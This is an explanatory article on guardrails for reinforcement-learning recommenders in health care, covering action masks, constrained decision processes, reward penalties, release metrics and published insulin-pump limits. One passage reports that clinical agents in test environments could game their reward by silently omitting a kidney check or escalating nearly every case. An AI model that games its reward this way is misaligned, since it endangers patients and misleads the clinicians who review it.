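# Guardrails on reinforcement-learning recommenders in health care, and their trade-off with patient outcomes

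## What a health recommender optimises, and what a guardrail adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software makes a series of decisions and uses the results to adjust later ones, aiming to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Some health software uses it to choose whether to send a patient a prompt, how much of a drug to give, or which treatment to suggest to a doctor in intensive care. Such a recommender optimises only the reward its designers defined, so they often add guardrails, which are limits meant to stop the pursuit of reward from causing harms they have specified.

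### The vocabulary, through an exercise app

An app for people who take insulin might suggest rest, a gentle walk or a hard exercise session each day. Exercise is good for these patients. *Exercise in type 1 diabetes*, a study of more than 420,000 exercise sessions, cites better fitness, lower insulin requirements and improved quality of life. But exercise can also push blood sugar dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), during the session, just after it or later, often at night. According to the review *Diabetes Mellitus and Long-Distance Running*, the delayed episodes can come 6 to 28 hours after vigorous exercise, largely because the body has become more sensitive to insulin and the muscles are still taking up glucose. Activity also raises the risk for people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, according to Riddell, Heller and colleagues (2025) in *The effect of once-weekly insulin icodec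 vs once-daily basal insulin*.

The app's state is the information it holds about a patient when it chooses, such as recent glucose readings, insulin taken and yesterday's exercise. Its action is one of the three suggestions. The reward is a number the app receives afterwards, such as the minutes of activity the patient completed. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. It may be partly random, so the same state sometimes leads to a walk and sometimes to rest.

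Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give the standard notation. At decision time $t$ the recommender observes a state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history, the problem is a Markov decision process. The value of a policy $\pi$ for a patient who starts in state $s$ is then

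$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^{2}R_3+\cdots \ \big|\ \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi\big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. It amounts to looking roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions ahead, or ten decisions if $\gamma$ is 0.9. Training searches for a policy that makes this value large. Blood sugar appears nowhere in the formula unless the designers put it into $R_t$ or restrict which policies the search may return.

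The simplest recommenders are contextual bandits, which choose each action by estimating its immediate reward in the current state, so the sum above stops after its first term. Full reinforcement learning also estimates how today's action changes tomorrow's state. In the exercise app, for example, a hard session can leave the patient more sensitive to insulin into the next day. Gazi and colleagues point out that repeated decisions about one person are unlikely to fit the bandit's assumptions. Designers still have reason to use a bandit because a single patient supplies little data and a shorter horizon gives steadier estimates, although it biases the recommender towards short-term results. Planning ahead does not fix an incomplete reward, however. If the reward counts only activity, a recommender that plans weeks ahead will account for a night of low blood sugar only to the extent that the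 patient exercises less afterwards.

A recommender can learn from records of past care or from live patients. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes learning from records as the usual case in health care, because unsafe experimentation on patients is unacceptable. But the records only partly capture why clinicians made their choices. A learned policy may also favour a rare action where the records contain the least evidence about it, which is why offline evaluation (estimating from old records how a new policy would perform) is a subject of its own. Live learning adapts to the patients using the system, but it has to explore, so the exercise app would sometimes have to suggest a hard session without a good estimate of what will follow. Zhao ties the choice between the two to reversibility. A low-stakes message can support cautious learning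 on live users, while a drug or device may need prior evidence and close oversight. Many projects use simulated patients instead, and their results depend on how accurate the simulator is.

A recommender needs a reward soon after each action, but health outcomes seldom arrive that quickly. Designers therefore tend to reward a proximal outcome, measured shortly after the recommendation, in the hope that it leads to the desired clinical outcome. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a smoking-cessation study in which the proximal outcome was whether the participant had used a self-regulatory strategy in the past hour, and the long-term goal was seven consecutive days of abstinence by week 12. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* notes that proximal outcomes are often the mediators through which an intervention affects the clinical outcome.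 The link between the two outcomes is a hypothesis about the illness that training the recommender does not test.

### Uses, from phone prompts to intensive care

App prompts are the mildest use. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of Oralytics, a toothbrushing study. One hour before the user's morning and evening brushing times, the software decides whether to send an encouraging message. The reward is how long the user then brushes, and the software updates its estimates once a week.

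Drug dosing has the same formal structure. Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, compares the walking app HeartSteps with a recommender for dosing the anaesthetic propofol. HeartSteps sends a walking suggestion or stays silent, and its reward is the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The propofol recommender gives a dose or withholds it, and its reward rises as the bispectral index, a monitor reading of the depth of anaesthesia, approaches its target. With a decision every five seconds, two minutes of anaesthesia allow more than 16 million dosing sequences. The propofol work was theoretical and used a pharmacological model in place of patients.

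Ribba also distinguishes between getting people to follow an app's recommendations and finding the right amount to recommend. Many existing apps focus mainly on getting people to comply. An app could become very good at persuading people who take insulin to exercise, and still recommend too much. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of how much to recommend, with a recommender for type 1 diabetes that suggests the amount and timing of both insulin doses and carbohydrate intake.

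Zhao describes intensive care as the most visible branch of the field and sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) as its recurring test case. Researchers use hospital records to learn when to give fluids and when to give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In those records, clinicians treated the sickest patients differently, for reasons the data only partly show. Systems also differ in how much authority they have, from those that only generate hypotheses to those that control a device. Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible the action, the stronger the required evidence should be.

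### What counts as a guardrail

To build a guardrail, designers must name a harm, choose a harm signal that represents it in the data, and decide what happens when the signal or its forecast crosses a limit. In the exercise app, the harm might be hypoglycaemia in the day after a session, and the signal might be a glucose reading below a stated level.

A recommender's objective is to maximise reward, whereas most guardrails only keep harm within bounds. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a framework for managing chronic disease, separates the two strictly. Clinical and regulatory constraints set limits from outside the software, which does not learn them and cannot trade them against expected reward. For example, a clinician must review high-dose medication before it starts, whatever the software's confidence in the recommendation. A penalty inside the reward would not qualify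 as a guardrail by this standard, because the recommender can still choose an action that incurs it. But penalties serve the same purpose, so it is more useful to count them as a weak form of guardrail than to leave them out of the comparison.

A guardrail also differs from a prediction threshold. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* describes an app that offers help according to a person's scores for craving, self-efficacy and expectations of gambling. Cut-offs on these scores determine who needs the intervention. A guardrail may use a cut-off too, such as no hard exercise below a certain glucose level, but it exists to prevent harm that the recommender itself could cause.

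An organisation's general safety policies are broader and vaguer than guardrails. A company may promise to put patients first, train its staff and investigate incidents without limiting what its software recommends. Zhao similarly criticises the label "safe RL" in research papers, and asks authors to state which failure they are controlling, over what time scale, and who has the authority to intervene.

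### Four places to put one

Designers can add a guardrail by restricting the permitted actions, setting a ceiling within the learning problem, including a penalty in the reward, or making it part of the decision to release or withdraw a policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers techniques for limiting the recommender itself, including action masks, shields and constrained decision processes. The use of guardrails in release decisions comes instead from online experiments.

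A hard limit restricts which actions the system can recommend. When a patient's glucose is already low, the exercise app removes the strenuous session from that day's options, however large its expected benefit. The system can also check an action after choosing it. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of simulated diabetes care, recommended insulin doses and meals must pass safety gates before they take effect. If no action passes, the system needs a fallback, such as rest or referral to a clinician.

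A ceiling inside the learning problem leaves every action available and limits how much harm the policy causes on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{total reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{harm}]\le\kappa .$$

This is the constrained Markov decision process. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) applies it to sepsis records. The harm signal is 1 whenever an action breaks a rule drawn from treatment guidelines, for instance by giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids, and the ceiling $\kappa$ is 0.10. For the study's best model, the constraint cut guideline violations from 13.1% to 5.3%, compared with 7.9% for the clinicians in the records. The model's estimated value fell slightly, from 0.679 to 0.662, compared with 0.528 for the clinicians. These are estimates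 from past records, not results from patients treated on the model's recommendations, and breaking a guideline does not necessarily injure the patient.

A penalty in the reward is simpler to build. The designers choose a penalty weight and subtract that amount for each unit of harm, so a low glucose reading cancels some of the credit for exercise. The simulated diabetes study penalises low blood sugar more than high because it is more acutely dangerous. It uses predicted glucose as well as the current reading to catch delayed effects, such as those of overlapping insulin doses. Enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty, so Zhao advises against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards.

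People, or a release process they have set up, decide whether to release or withdraw a policy, and they rely on guardrail metrics to do so. The term comes from online experiments in which technology companies show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Microsoft's experimentation team, gives an early definition. It separates the metrics that define success from guardrail metrics, which are weak indicators of success but which a team does not want to harm significantly when it decides whether to ship a feature. Its example is page load time. A team tolerates the small slowdown that a new feature usually causes, but generally does not allow a large one.

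Later work made the rule more formal. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), based on practice at the music service Spotify, applies a non-inferiority test to guardrail metrics, which means the data must rule out a deterioration larger than a margin fixed beforehand. An experiment meant to increase music listening might use podcast minutes as its guardrail, to check that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020), a textbook chapter, distinguishes guardrails that protect the business from those that reveal a faulty experiment, such as one whose group sizes do not match the intended split. In *AgentX* (2026), a system for improving commercial recommenders, only severe deterioration blocks a change automatically. Moderate deterioration sends the change to human reviewers, and some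 measures are only monitored.

Borrowing the term "guardrail metric" from web companies carries a risk in health care. A slow page annoys users, and the company can restore the old version the same afternoon. A guardrail metric for hypoglycaemia detects harm only after patients have suffered it, so it is a poor substitute for a limit applied before the recommendation is sent.

### Why one reward rarely suffices

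In medicine, it is hard to give every harm the correct weight in the reward, because benefits and harms differ in timing, frequency and reversibility. With the correct weights, designers could in principle leave the rest to training. Exercise improves fitness gradually, and a patient who misses a session can go the next day. Severe hypoglycaemia develops within hours, affects few sessions, and can do lasting damage. The data therefore contain much more information about the ordinary benefit than about the rare harm, and an average over all sessions can look excellent while a few patients come to serious harm. Zhao likewise notes that a ceiling on average harm may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe.

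The obvious single measures all have problems. Death matters but is too infrequent to guide most individual decisions, a reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and adherence can rise whether or not the treatment helps. A weighted mixture avoids depending on any one measure, but the weights involve judgements about timing and severity that researchers cannot settle from any dataset. Zhao suggests varying the weights as a primary analysis. If a small change in them produces a qualitatively different policy, the researchers have found a problem in how they specified the goal and have no grounds for preferring either policy.

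*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports that, in test environments, changing the reward moved the software between different kinds of error without producing the intended balance. The paper warns that a system for reviewing prescription refills could ask fewer questions by silently omitting a kidney check, and that one for assessing acute patients could appear alert to emergencies only because it escalates so many cases. A system built to avoid such misses could request every available finding and delay care. A clinician who reviews only the final recommendation may not notice any of these problems.

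## Hard limits on what may be recommended

Hard limits work by shortening the list of possible recommendations before the software ranks them.

### From a list of candidates to one recommendation

At each decision the software first lists its candidate actions, which for the exercise app are rest, a walk and a hard session. It checks each candidate against the rules, using what it currently knows about the patient, and deletes those that a rule bars. It then ranks the rest by expected reward and recommends the best one. If the list is empty, it uses the fallback or calls a clinician. Writing $\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(s)$ for the actions that no rule bars in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward the recommender expects if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards, the choice is

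$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

Expected reward has no influence on which actions belong to $\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(s)$, which is why a large enough reward cannot buy an exception.

When a recommender chooses partly at random, as many do, the filter has to act on probabilities. The software scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 for rest, walk and hard session become probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Programmers usually bar an action by subtracting a large number from its score, which is called masking. As *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the resulting probability is only virtually zero. If the programmer subtracted 10 from the hard session's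 score, the app would still suggest it about nine times in 100,000 decisions. Deleting the action from the list makes its probability exactly zero, though subtracting a much larger number is enough in practice.

A rule can use a measurement, such as the latest glucose reading, or a forecast, such as the lowest glucose expected overnight. A rule based on a forecast can catch delayed harms, but it fails when the forecast is wrong, for instance because the patient has not told the app about a long bicycle ride. Both kinds of rule limit only what the software recommends, so the patient may still go for a run, or may rest all evening and have dangerously low glucose overnight.

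### Filtering during training or afterwards

Designers can apply the filter while the recommender learns, or train the recommender without restrictions and add the filter before release. Both approaches block the same recommendations, but they can lead to very different plans.

Suppose the exercise app plans over two days and its reward is minutes of activity. If the patient rests today, they will manage a 60-minute hard session tomorrow. If they walk for 20 minutes today, they will be too tired for the hard session and will walk for another 20 minutes tomorrow. A learner trained without restrictions recommends rest today, because 60 minutes is more than 40. Now suppose a rule will bar the hard session tomorrow. If a filter enforces the rule only after training, the app still recommends rest today, then replaces the hard session with a 20-minute walk, for a total of 20 minutes. If the filter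 is also in place during training, the app learns to recommend a walk on both days, for a total of 40. Both methods prevent the hard session, but filtering only after training halves the patient's activity, because the app recommends rest in preparation for a session that the filter will remove.

The difference comes from how the learner values the next state. In Q-learning, a common method that estimates $Q$ directly, the software adjusts its estimate towards the target

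$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\,\in\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(s')}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state that follows. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* restricts the maximum to permitted actions in this way. Without the restriction, the value of a forbidden action tomorrow raises the estimated value of whatever leads to it today. A contextual bandit does not plan ahead, so it avoids this particular mistake.

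Most of the experimental evidence on masking comes from games. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that masking matters more as the number of invalid actions grows. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a study of a real-time strategy game, tested a partial version that applies the mask when choosing actions but ignores it when updating the policy. This version can do as well as full masking in simple tasks, but it did worse in the full game. These results don't show how large the effects would be for patients, but the mechanism does not depend on the game.

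A policy trained with a filter comes to depend on it. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that policies trained with masks fail when the mask is removed, because they never learned to tell valid actions from invalid ones. In a game this wastes a move, but a health recommender could make the suggestions its designers had ruled out. If the filter fails, the system should therefore switch to the fallback and never use the unfiltered policy.

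The same paper explains why leaving the mask out of training doesn't solve the problem. When an action is invalid in the states the learner visits, training lowers its probability there. Because the software uses the same parameters for all states, the probability also falls in states where the action is valid. The effect is strongest for actions that are invalid during most of training. In medicine, such an action would be a rescue treatment that is essential for a few patients but wrong for nearly everyone else. Using the same mask in training and after release avoids both problems, as long as the designers retrain the policy when a rule changes.

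### SAFE_DTx: a predictor and a rule-bound planner

*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) describes a complete architecture built around a filter of this kind for digital therapeutics, which are software treatments for conditions such as depression, attention disorders and chronic pain. It proposes separating the part that predicts how a patient will respond from the part that decides what the patient may be offered. Rim does not claim to introduce a new learning algorithm.

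The predictor takes in recent sessions, symptom reports, engagement, physiological readings and context such as the time of day. For each candidate action, it forecasts a short-term response and estimates the uncertainty. In one of Rim's examples, it forecasts with 90% confidence that a relaxation exercise will reduce stress by 2 points on a 10-point scale within an hour. Developers would retrain the predictor periodically and offline, so that its behaviour does not shift suddenly during treatment.

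The planner removes every action that breaks a rule, then searches the remaining actions for the one with the highest predicted response. Medical experts write the rules for each condition before release. For example, a rule might exclude high-intensity exercise for a patient who has recently reported fatigue or distress. The planner can simulate a whole week of treatment, but Rim expects it to often look only one step ahead, which makes it close to a bandit algorithm.

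Two further safeguards override the ranking. If confidence in the prediction falls below a preset threshold, the planner switches to a clinically validated, lowest-risk protocol and flags the patient on a clinician's dashboard. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, or mood drops below a danger threshold, the planner can only alert a clinician or caregiver. The confidence threshold is the weaker safeguard because a wrong prediction can still have high confidence, in which case only the expert rules can stop a bad recommendation.

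Rim tested the design on 100 virtual patients with depression over 56 days. The simulator tracked each patient's daily mood and fatigue. Patients engaged erratically, and interventions that were too frequent or too intense had a small chance of causing a sharp drop in mood. The reward was for completing the day's session. Rim compared the safe strategy with a fixed schedule and with a greedy strategy that always chose the action with the best historical long-term result, regardless of the patient's current state.

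| Strategy | Sessions completed | Completion rate | Mood volatility | Unsafe days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE_DTx | 1,146 | 88.8% | 0.93 | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 2,034 | 72.6% | 2.56 | 1,227 (21.9%) |
| Greedy | 2,098 | 41.1% | 3.04 | 2,895 (51.7%) |

These figures do not fully support the paper's account of them. The paper describes the fixed schedule as safe and free of explicit incidents, although 1,227 days on it were unsafe. It also credits SAFE_DTx with greater total engagement, but SAFE_DTx had the fewest completed sessions, despite having the highest completion rate. If the rate means completed sessions as a share of those offered, SAFE_DTx offered about 1,290 sessions over 5,600 patient-days, while the fixed schedule offered 2,800, or one every other day. Virtual patients on SAFE_DTx therefore completed about 11 sessions each in eight weeks, compared with 20 on the fixed schedule.

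That gap matters because frequent sessions can cause mood crashes in the simulator, so a planner that offers half as many will avoid many of the crashes whether or not its individual choices are good. Rim also reports better final outcomes, but these follow from the simulator's assumptions about how sessions affect mood, and real patients with depression might do worse with so few sessions. The comparison also leaves the filter's effect unclear, because neither alternative was the same planner without its rules.

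A simulation written by the designer is still useful for finding mistakes, such as code that fails to apply a rule, two rules that conflict, or a fallback that never starts. A forbidden recommendation in simulation is good evidence of a software fault, but zero violations are much weaker evidence of safety, because the designer also decided what counts as unsafe, how patients reach an unsafe state and how the planner prevents it. The simulation cannot show that the thresholds are medically right or that patients deteriorate in the ways the designer assumed.

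Rim calls the results strictly illustrative and acknowledges that there is no mathematical proof that SAFE_DTx will never take an unsafe action. Rim proposes testing the system on past usage logs, then letting clinicians review its recommendations in a pilot, and finally running a randomised trial. The trial would have to show that SAFE_DTx is no less safe than its comparator and produces more engagement.

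### A glucose recommender without an individual filter

By contrast, Hotta, Kytö and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, tested a recommender on people before giving it a safety filter. Their bandit suggests a maximum amount of carbohydrate for a meal (ten levels, from 10 to 100 grams) and a minimum walking time after it (six levels, from 5 to 30 minutes), which gives 60 possible actions. For each action, the software predicts what the person will actually eat and how long they will walk, then uses this to predict how much their glucose will rise over the next 90 minutes. A smaller rise earns a higher reward.

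Six healthy researchers from two Finnish universities received preset suggestions for six days, then personalised ones for three. The average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.80, carbohydrate intake fell from 60.5 to 39.1 grams, and walking time increased from 14.0 to 18.8 minutes. The study gives only early evidence of benefit, because it had so few participants and all of them received the personalised suggestions second.

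Hotta and colleagues chose all 60 actions from a clinically plausible range, which is a crude hard limit because it is the same for every patient at all times. They state that the system has no explicit mechanism to prevent clinically damaging recommendations, and that a suggestion within the range could still harm someone with a particular metabolic condition. The reward adds to this concern because it favours little carbohydrate and a long walk, which together could cause hypoglycaemia in a patient who has just injected insulin for a larger meal. The researchers want future versions to include safety constraints in the choice of action and to involve a clinician before patients receive recommendations.

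### Published limits in insulin products

Insulin software already uses hard limits in routine care. Automated insulin delivery systems read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust a pump. One of them, Tidepool Loop, grew out of Loop, an open-source app that people with diabetes built for themselves. In a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the non-profit Tidepool (2019) planned to add minimum and maximum values and warnings to the app's settings as "medically appropriate guardrails". The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, according to Tidepool. The twiist pump, which is on sale, uses a version of it that forecasts glucose six hours ahead and adjusts background insulin every five minutes, according to twiist. Loop calculates doses from a forecast and the patient's settings and does not learn a policy from rewards, but its limits would work equally well around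 a recommender that does.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop, a version of Tidepool Loop built into a pump, gives two of the limits. The user can set the correction range, which is the glucose level the software aims for, no lower than 87 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and no higher than 180. The glucose safety limit, a floor for predicted glucose, can be between 67 and 110 mg/dL but never above the bottom of the correction range. The open-source app has the same outer limits for these two settings, and LoopKit's *Therapy Settings*, its documentation, also lists a narrower recommended range for each:

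| Setting in the open-source Loop app | Allowed | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose safety limit | 67–110 mg/dL | 74–80 mg/dL |
| Correction range | 87–180 mg/dL | 100–115 mg/dL |
| Carbohydrate covered by one unit of insulin | 2–150 g | 4–28 g |
| Fall in glucose expected from one unit | 10–500 mg/dL | 16–399 mg/dL |

The app shows values outside the recommended range in yellow and those at the outer limit in red. Users cannot select a value beyond the outer limit, although people who build the app themselves can change the limits in its code.

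Limits on settings prevent impossible entries but still allow serious mistakes. For example, a patient who needs one unit of insulin for every 20 grams of carbohydrate might enter 5 grams by mistake. Both values are within the recommended range, but the calculated dose for a 60-gram meal rises from 3 units to 12. The glucose forecast uses the same wrong setting, so it may not show the resulting low blood sugar. twiist's *Safety Information* therefore warns users not to choose these settings without direction from their healthcare provider.

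Loop therefore also limits the doses themselves. According to LoopKit, the app gives insulin only if it predicts that glucose will stay above the safety limit for the next three hours. It refuses any single dose (a bolus) above the user's maximum and shows a warning. Doses that are individually acceptable can still add up to harm, so Loop also stops automatic doses before the insulin still active in the body exceeds twice the maximum bolus. Without this rule, a patient with a 9-unit maximum could in theory receive 43 units in an hour, because one mode can automatically give up to 40% of the maximum bolus (3.6 units) every five minutes. The active insulin limit for this patient is 18 units.

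Products handle a dose above the limit differently. iAPS, another open-source app, reduces an automatic background rate to the maximum without notifying the user, according to iAPS's *Pump Settings*. The pump keeps working, but the user may not realise that the software calculated a higher dose than it gave. The name of a limit can also suggest more protection than it offers. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Basal Limit Feature* describes a cap that catches typing errors, such as entering a background rate of 2.0 units instead of 0.2, but does not apply to the company's automated dosing algorithm.

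These rules all depend on the data available to the software. DEKA Loop has no record of insulin that a patient injects separately, and the drug hydroxyurea can make its sensor readings inaccurate, so the FDA summary warns against both. Sharp thresholds also mean that small differences can change the result. The company ran about a million random 24-hour simulations to compare DEKA Loop with the original, and in 0.24% of them the results diverged because tiny differences in computer arithmetic put a value on opposite sides of a threshold. The regulator concluded that the software had behaved as expected. An ordinary sensor error is far larger than a rounding difference, so a patient close to a limit may get insulin at one reading and none at the next without any real change in their condition.

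### Three hard cases

Sometimes the rules leave a patient with no permitted action. The sepsis study described earlier had a rule against high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids. A hospital could reasonably add a rule against more fluid for patients with a failing heart, and both rules might then apply to a patient in shock. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for long enough becomes seriously ill, so an insulin pump needs a fallback that continues treatment. A comparison of pumps by ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, describes a fallback called Safe Basal, which delivers a background rate of insulin without adjusting it to glucose readings or adding automatic corrections. It may start when delivery reaches a maximum or minimum, when sensor data are lost, or when the system flags the sensor as possibly inaccurate.

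A fallback that calls a clinician works only if someone answers in time, and designers must also decide what the patient receives while waiting. Before release, they can run the rules over past records and count how often no permitted option remains. This is much easier than evaluating a policy because it doesn't require estimating how patients would have responded to different treatment. If the rules often leave no option, they need an order of priority.

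Hard limits also cause difficulty when a patient's normal or desired readings fall outside the allowed range. An app that requires a resting heart rate of at least 50 would never suggest exercise to an athlete whose resting rate is 45. Pregnancy is a real example in diabetes care, because pregnant patients usually aim for lower glucose. T1D Exchange (2026) describes a woman who switched to twiist in anticipation of pregnancy and used a correction range of 87 to 110 mg/dL. The software would not have accepted a value below 87. According to the FDA summary, DEKA Loop is not indicated during pregnancy, which avoids the problem by excluding pregnant patients.

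Measuring each patient against their own baseline can make an illness look normal, even though it seems fairer. Someone with frequent low glucose may have stopped noticing the symptoms, and a rule that adapted to their usual readings would be most permissive for the patients at greatest risk. Loop's two sets of limits are a better model. The outer limits apply to everyone, and a clinician can choose an unusual value within them for a stated reason. Some patients will still need a value outside the outer limits, which requires a different product or a clinician with authority to override the rule.

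A coach that writes free text is harder to limit, because nobody can list all its possible sentences and delete the bad ones. Banning words such as "strenuous" would not stop it from telling a patient with low glucose to go out and beat their personal best. Designers can keep a hard limit by separating the decision from the wording. The recommender chooses from a short list such as rest, walk or refer, the filter removes whatever the rules bar, and the language model only phrases the result. Using messages that clinicians have approved in advance is safer still, but makes the conversation less natural.

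If the coach must be free to compose its own messages, a second program has to check each one. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* offers a partial precedent. It trains a classifier to predict which actions are valid and uses it in place of the rule-based mask after training. But that classifier learns from a mask that is always correct. For free text, the labels would come from human reviewers who sometimes disagree, and the classifier would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a coach sends 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them are unsafe, and the classifier catches 95% of those. Five unsafe messages would still reach patients every day. Such a classifier may be well worth having, but designers should not call it a hard limit, because it makes harmful messages less frequent without ruling them out.

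### Do the rules make the learner unnecessary?

If experts can write down which decisions are safe, it might seem simpler to follow their rules and leave out the learning. This argument against reinforcement learning is strongest for products like Loop, which patients use without it. Loop has a forecast, a dosing calculation and a set of limits. A fixed method is also easier to test, and its behaviour does not change with new data.

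Rules that exclude dangerous decisions rarely identify the best of those that remain. Sepsis, for example, has no agreed optimal treatment, especially for doses of fluids and vasopressors, according to University of York's *Yan Jia*, a profile of a safety assurance researcher. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* calls the management of blood pressure and circulation in these patients controversial despite decades of research. Doctors may agree that certain extreme doses are wrong and still disagree about the doses in between. A learner could help them choose, if the records contain enough information to compare the options.

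The two methods can also work together. A team at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses for sepsis. Imperial's *Translational AI in Critical Care* reports that researchers later tested such systems on safety scenarios defined by experts and compared them with human clinicians. They could improve the system's performance by adjusting its reward, while leaving it to make decisions within safety limits that experts had set in advance.

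Whether those decisions justify the added complexity depends on how much the permitted actions differ in their effects. A learner may add a great deal if the best choice varies between patients in ways that clinicians cannot easily predict, but it adds only cost and uncertainty if the filter usually leaves one action, or several that work equally well. Designers can test this by comparing the learner with a simple fixed policy that has the same filter and fallback. Rim's simulation did not make this comparison, because its fixed schedule lacked the planner's safety rules. Hotta and colleagues compared preset with personalised suggestions, but neither phase had an individual filter.

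The objection also assumes that the rules are complete. Experts can exclude only the dangers that they recognise and can express in terms of the available data, so the rules miss unrecorded drug interactions and patients nobody anticipated. Zhao asks developers to document which safety rules are inviolable before comparing algorithms. A learner does not fill the gaps in that list, and may even learn to recommend harmful actions that the list permits, because they can still earn a high reward. Clinicians who have used a fixed policy for years have at least had time to discover some of its dangers.

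## Limits on the average rate of harm

A hard limit works when experts can recognise in advance the states in which a recommendation is wrong. But some risk remains even after careful filtering. For example, a patient with normal glucose sometimes has low blood sugar after intense exercise, and an app can rule that out only by never suggesting intense exercise. Designers who accept some harm can instead limit how often it occurs on average.

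### The constrained Markov decision process

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) described earlier sets a limit of this kind. In the exercise app, the harm signal $C_t$ could be 1 if a low-sugar event follows the suggestion and 0 if not. With a ceiling $d$, and with harm discounted in the same way as reward, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t}R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t}C_t\Big]\le d .$$

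*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows several harm signals, each with its own ceiling on expected harm. This expectation averages over the patients who use the app, their varying responses and any randomness in the policy. Each ceiling therefore applies to the policy as a whole, and one patient's bad night does not violate it.

Discounting complicates the choice of $d$. To allow a steady rate of 2 events per 1,000 days, with one decision a day and $\gamma=0.9$, designers would have to set $d$ to the discounted total, $0.002/(1-0.9)=0.02$. Discounting also counts an event 22 days from now about a tenth as much as one today, so a policy could meet the ceiling partly by postponing harm. A limit on the long-run average rate, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses in its treatment of the CMDP, avoids this problem.

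The ceiling must also be achievable. If patients who rest still have 3 low-sugar events per 1,000 days for reasons unrelated to exercise, no suggestion can bring the total down to 2. Most of the theory assumes that at least one policy stays strictly below the ceiling, an assumption called Slater's condition. The designers could satisfy it by limiting only the events that the app's suggestions cause, but they would need a comparison group to estimate that number.

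### The exercise app with a limit of two events

The following numbers are invented, for a case in which all patients are in the same state and one day's suggestion does not affect the next.

| Suggestion | Active minutes added per day | Low-sugar events caused per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle walk | 10 | 1 |
| Hard session | 16 | 5 |

Without a limit, the app suggests the hard session every day, which adds 16 minutes of activity a day and causes 5 events per 1,000 days. Suppose the designers allow only 2 events per 1,000 days. Suggesting only walks would cause 1, half of what the limit allows. If the app suggests the hard session with probability $p$ and the walk otherwise, it causes $1+4p$ events and adds $10+6p$ minutes. The largest $p$ within the limit is $1/4$, which gives 11.5 minutes. Mixing hard sessions with rest would give only 6.4 minutes. The best policy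 therefore suggests the hard session a quarter of the time and the walk otherwise, and the limit reduces added activity by 4.5 minutes a day.

If the designers allowed 3 events per 1,000 days, $p$ would rise to a half and the activity to 13 minutes a day. Each extra event allowed thus adds 1.5 minutes a day, which is the Lagrange multiplier. Over 1,000 days that is 1,500 minutes, so by setting the limit the designers implicitly value one low-sugar event at 25 hours of exercise. Clinicians can debate that figure more easily than an abstract limit on events.

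The amount of exercise lost for each event avoided depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is below 1 event, the app has to replace walks with rest, and each event avoided reduces exercise by 10 minutes a day, or about 167 hours over the 1,000 days. If the ceiling is above 5 events, the limit no longer affects the policy, so the multiplier is zero. Clinicians who think that avoiding an event is worth more than 25 hours of exercise but less than 167 should set the ceiling at 1, and the app would then always suggest the walk.

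### How software finds the multiplier

A real recommender does not know these rates in advance. The usual method combines reward and limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

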